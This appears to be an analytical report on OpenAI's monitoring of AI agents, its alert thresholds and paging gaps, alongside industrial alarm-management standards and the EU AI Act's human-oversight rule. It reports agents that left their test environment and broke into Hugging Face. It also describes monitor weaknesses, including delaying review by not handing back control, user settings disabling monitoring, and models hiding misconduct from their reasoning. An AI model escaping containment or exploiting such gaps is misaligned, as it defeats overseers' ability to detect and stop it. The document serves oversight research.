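The probes have a low threshold so that they miss little, but they also raise many false alarms. Later layers remove most of these before a person sees them, much as filters do in security centres. At layer 2, a security investigator looks for cases that need someone to intervene, while a separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study. This separation could keep research cases out of the urgent queue.

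Because the probes may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If each stretch of an agent's activity has an independent 5% chance of selection, the chance of sampling at least one of n suspicious stretches is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for a single stretch, 51% for 14 and 90% for 45. The sample is therefore much more useful against an agent that misbehaves for days than against one that does a single harmful thing, though in both cases layer 1 must still detect the problem.

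OpenAI skips the probes and starts at layer 1 for its most important training runs and for its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks these whenever the agent ends its turn and hands back control, and whenever it summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Until then, an agent that keeps working without a break could go unreviewed for some time.

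In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between kinds of work. GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases as a monitor than the smaller Terra and Luna versions. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference.

The monitors check a model's work while it continues, and a flag does not automatically interrupt training or change the model's rewards. If OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to hide its reasoning while continuing the misconduct. Leaving the rewards unchanged protects the evidence that monitors depend on, but it makes the human response more important, because a flag alone does not affect the run. OpenAI also reports that newer models have gained more control over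 what their written reasoning reveals, so the absence of a flag may become less reassuring.

### When an alert can wake someone

According to Diario TI, false alarms still make it impractical for OpenAI to send staff urgent pages at all hours for every kind of work. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. For most other work, pages go out only during working hours, and for employees' use of Codex they are switched off.

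This is a reasonable response to a low PPV, but a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours if work resumed at 9 a.m. on Monday.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September 2026 all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. With only four cases, this could be a coincidence, but tests and training runs continue over the weekend, when fewer people are there to watch them. The September alert concerned frontier training, so it could still wake someone under the current arrangement, but the other three concerned tests. In August, OpenAI promised to page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts in general, and the later description seems narrower. If tests now count as other work, an alert like the one on 27 June could wait until Monday.

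An automatic pause would help most in these gaps because nobody has to be woken to stop the agent. If a false alarm stops an agent on Friday evening, a weekend of work is lost, which may be tolerable.

### Replaying the July breach

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour with the current monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face in the original incident. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying the warning would have given responders time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services".

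The replay is good evidence that the main problem with the old monitors was that nobody had switched them on for these tests. It is weaker evidence that the new monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at finding exactly these kinds of behaviour. No outside group has published a check of the result.

Even a perfect replay can test only detection. On 27 June, responders had a true alert, with two weeks to spare, and had traced it to the right agents. An alert that described the agents' intentions would have been harder to mistake for ordinary test activity, and the 30-minute rule would have required a pause. But the September run continued for two and a half hours despite a good alert and the rule. A fuller test would replay the alert to on-call staff who did not know it was an exercise and measure how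 long they took to stop the run.

OpenAI ran a similar replay for the long-running model it had paused earlier in the year. It found that the new monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than before and missed only ones that OpenAI judged to be minor. The monitor can pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue, so it has the same default as the 30-minute rule. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. Such adjustments are necessary to keep people using the system, but the FAA's experience at Guam is a reason to measure how many real problems each one lets through.

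### What the published figures leave out

A few months before the breach, OpenAI's monitoring record had looked reassuring. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the company had monitored tens of millions of sessions of employees using coding agents over five months. No session set off an alert of the highest severity. About 1,000 set off a moderate alert that called for human review, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

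That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read every one carefully. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one session in 20,000 set off a moderate alert. Even if every alert was false, the false alarm rate at that level was therefore at most about 0.005%. But these figures don't show the hit rate, because a monitor that missed almost everything would also have produced few alerts.

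The absence of severe alerts also applied only to the work that the monitor covered. The July agents were taking tests outside its coverage, so the lack of alerts was not evidence of how they were behaving. For the same reason, the March figures could not show that OpenAI's agents in general were behaving well.

Even the covered work had gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent three weeks from 21 July trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. Diario TI summarises what they found in the version that preceded the expansion:

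- About 10% of the Codex traffic that the monitor should have checked between May and July may have gone unreviewed.
- The monitor checked an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could put off the check by continuing to work.
- Settings that a user's software controlled could switch off monitoring for new agents.

OpenAI has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first wrote that all the fixes were complete, then corrected this on 29 October. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and the testers did not examine the later changes. The exercise is still the most useful outside evidence about the system, because the testers looked for cases the monitor missed.

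OpenAI does not appear to have published a false alarm rate for the expanded system, and Diario TI notes that the October description gives no detection rates either. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of the alerts that reach staff are true without both rates and an estimate of how often agents misbehave. The limits on night-time paging suggest that, for much of the work, too few alerts are true to justify waking staff.

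Anthropic has published more about errors than OpenAI, though for different systems. It has given false positive rates for its conversation monitor and for Claude Code's classifier, and has reported how many flagged transcripts its staff review. OpenAI's accounts of June and September describe what people did after a true alert and how long they took. If companies published both kinds of record for the same monitor, researchers could test whether staff respond more slowly as the share of false alerts rises.

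## Alarm standards and the EU rule on human oversight

OpenAI wrote its own rules for when an alert should stop a run. Refineries and chemical plants have shared standards that limit how many alarms an operator receives. The EU has passed a law that sets out what people overseeing some AI systems must be able to understand and do.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says operators faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. In its investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes.

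Two operators had to deal with the alarms. Even if they had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Many of the alarms probably reflected real disturbances, so the problem was overload more than false alarms. HSE also found that the alarms were poorly prioritised, which made it harder to pick out the ones that pointed to the blocked vessel.

### Limits on alarms

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published its alarm guidance, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set similar limits. The table gives the main targets, as listed in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

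| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 per 10 minutes |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% |
| Alarms by priority | About 5% high, 15% medium, 80% low |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) |

A flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five.

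The average limit allows an operator about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover before the next one. The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is for emergencies, when the operator has to work faster. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe research that supports this limit. Researchers estimated from videos of simulator training that operators take about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. Other research suggests that people should not be busy more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

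Under HSE's principles, every alarm must also have a defined response, and the operator must have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If the operator can do nothing about a condition, it should not set off an alarm. This rules out many of the correct but useless alarms that nurses and air traffic controllers receive.

Priorities matter most when there are too many alarms to answer. If 5% of Milford Haven's last 275 alarms had been high priority, the two operators would have had about 14 to deal with. Dividing them, they could have spent a minute and a half on each. This would have helped only if the engineers had given high priority to the right alarms.

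The standards also let operators "shelve", or temporarily hide, a nuisance alarm. Shelving has safeguards such as a time limit, which the FAA's restriction at Guam lacked.

Regulators use these standards, although they are not laws. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice. The EU's Seveso directive, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires procedures for alarm management (IChemE presentation, 2021).

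IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, covers how devices rank alarms by urgency and how those alarms look and sound, but it does not limit how many a nurse receives. In the San Francisco intensive care units, each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day. A nurse covering two beds would hear about 2.6 every ten minutes, more than twice the industrial target.

### Whether plants meet the limits and whether it helps

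Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. But none stayed within the emergency limit. Two came close, with no more than 20 alarms in any ten minutes, though they may not have had a serious upset. At 24 consoles, the rate exceeded 100 in ten minutes at least once.

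Companies had better records for their well-run consoles, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. But the averages included emergencies, which made normal operation look busier than it was.

Plants can greatly reduce alarms without switching off useful ones. One site reviewed its alarms and then dealt with the most frequent ones every month. By the third year, its alarm rate was about 6% of the original, even though it had added more kinds of alarm. At another site, fixing or removing the most troublesome alarms cut the rate by nearly 40%. Many of those alarms went off for routine changes or duplicated other alarms.

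Reising and Montgomery measured how many alarms operators received, but not how well they responded. Two experiments at Louisiana State University did measure responses. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first, which used a simulated pipeline. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the students who took part responded equally fast to one, two, five or ten alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly to 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the delay.

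In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators at higher alarm rates for an hour at a time. They took about 19 seconds per alarm when 15 alarms arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At that speed, 30 alarms take about 13 minutes to handle, so a queue built up. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

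The results suggest that the emergency limit of ten alarms is cautious, at least for people with nothing else to do. They don't directly support the stricter average of one, since the students did no better at one alarm than at ten. But operators also have to run the plant, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether months of frequent alarms would teach people to ignore them.

A low average rate doesn't guarantee that operators will respond, either. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG, a group that publishes safety guidance for the oil and gas industry, reports that operators had routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, or two to three every ten minutes, and 8,500 during one incident. The everyday rate was close to the average of 2.3 every ten minutes at the consoles Reising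 and Montgomery studied, and lower per person if several operators shared the alarms. Operators may have ignored the alarms because they were useless rather than because there were too many to answer.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. A provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

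- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

The article sets a number in only one requirement. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if applying it would be disproportionate.

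Article 14 sets no limit on false alarms, no standard for calibration and no maximum workload for reviewers. Other parts of the Act require providers to state how accurate a system is, but accuracy alone does not determine how many alerts a person receives or what share of them are true. The technical standards meant to accompany the Act could supply the figures missing from Article 14.

The article names over-reliance as a danger but does not mention the opposite error, ignoring a system that is right. A hospital's sepsis model, for example, could count as high-risk if it is a medical device, and a doctor who dismisses a true alert may do as much harm as one who accepts a false one. The duty to enable correct interpretation could cover ignoring true alerts, but only on a broad reading.

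None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

Even then, the article may not cover much of the monitoring at AI companies. A coding agent that a company uses internally is high-risk only if it falls into one of the Act's categories, and the potential to do damage is not enough by itself.

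### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the main case against such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often make decisions worse. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person supervising it.

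Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review both before the agency went ahead.

The experiments on miscalibrated AI support part of this criticism. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, most recognised the problem but their decisions hardly improved. Making overseers aware of automation bias may have equally little effect. In the chemical-plant experiments, however, participants who had a quick way to check alarms judged them well even when most were false. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to stop assuming that oversight works than to do without it.

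Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can create an illusion of control and try to specify what it needs in order to work. They divide it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is a signal detection task, and it depends on three things:

- **Availability:** whether the relevant information reaches the overseer in time.
- **Detection:** whether the overseer notices it among everything else.
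- **Interpretation:** whether the overseer correctly judges how likely and how serious the problem is.

To intervene, the overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an effective action must be feasible without unacceptable drawbacks.

These questions help show what each kind of rule can fix. At Milford Haven, the operators received the information but could not pick out what mattered from 275 alarms, so a limit on alarms addresses the right problem. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw the agents' message board but did not understand how serious it was, and fewer alerts would not have helped them. Article 14 covers interpretation and the power to intervene, but a company could give someone a stop button and still send them more alerts than anyone could read.

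Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who oversees a system and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen when two people have to confirm a biometric match, which is presumably why the Act requires them to confirm it separately.

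The framework only partly answers Green. It doesn't specify how many alerts are too many or how accurate they must be, and the four trial uses did not test whether completing the template improves oversight. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which might also need technical limits on what they can do. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That standard is compatible with Green's demand for evidence before deployment, which an organisation could meet by testing its overseers.

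### An alarm limit for AI monitoring

The calculation behind the industrial limit of ten alarms in ten minutes also applies to reviewing AI transcripts, though the limit itself would make little sense there. A reviewer who spends 80% of an eight-hour day on alerts has 384 minutes for them. The number of alerts they can review in that time depends on how long each one takes.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a million transcripts, assuming they all arrive in one five-day week. The monitor raises 10,094 alerts at a 1% false alarm rate and 160 at the strictest threshold.

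| Time per alert | Alerts per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for 10,094 alerts | Reviewers needed for 160 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 38 | 53 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 316 | 5 |

A company with one reviewer who needs ten minutes per alert could comply with a workload limit by choosing the strictest threshold, but it would then miss 35 more dangerous transcripts. A rule that limited only the number of alerts would reward this choice, and would also have rewarded the FAA for blocking the warnings at Guam.

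Automatic filters make a workload limit even easier to meet. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts each week. At ten minutes each, that is little more than one day's work for one person, so the company would meet almost any limit. But the system's safety depends mostly on what happens to the flags that no person reviews. A useful rule would therefore also set a minimum hit rate for the whole system, which the company could measure with planted cases.

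At a refinery, engineers can also list the plant's alarms, work out what each one means and remove those that need no action. This is harder with AI agents, because an alert may concern behaviour nobody has seen before. Some of the industrial method still works, because a few causes, such as a scheduled security test or a badly written rule, often produce many alerts. An AI company could look for these causes every month, as the refineries do. It would have to suppress the resulting alerts narrowly, though, since an agent or attacker could hide behind any activity the monitor ignores.

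Defining a response to each alert is also harder. An operator who sees a tank overfilling knows to cut the flow, but someone who sees an agent probing a network may not know whether it is an attack, a test or a mistake. The first response doesn't have to depend on the answer, though. A company can require the reviewer to save the logs, cut the agent's network access and call a named colleague while the investigation continues. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff must similarly pause when they cannot rule out a serious breach.

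Priorities raise a similar difficulty. A plant's engineers can rank alarms in advance by how bad the consequences could be and how soon they could follow, whereas a monitor's score usually measures how suspicious something looks. An AI company could instead base priority on what an agent has access to, ranking an agent in a sealed test environment below one that can reach the internet or change live systems. Reserving the top level for 5% of alerts would be a useful check on such a ranking but a poor target, because a company could always meet it by relabelling alerts, and more than 5% may deserve the top level on a day when many agents misbehave at once.
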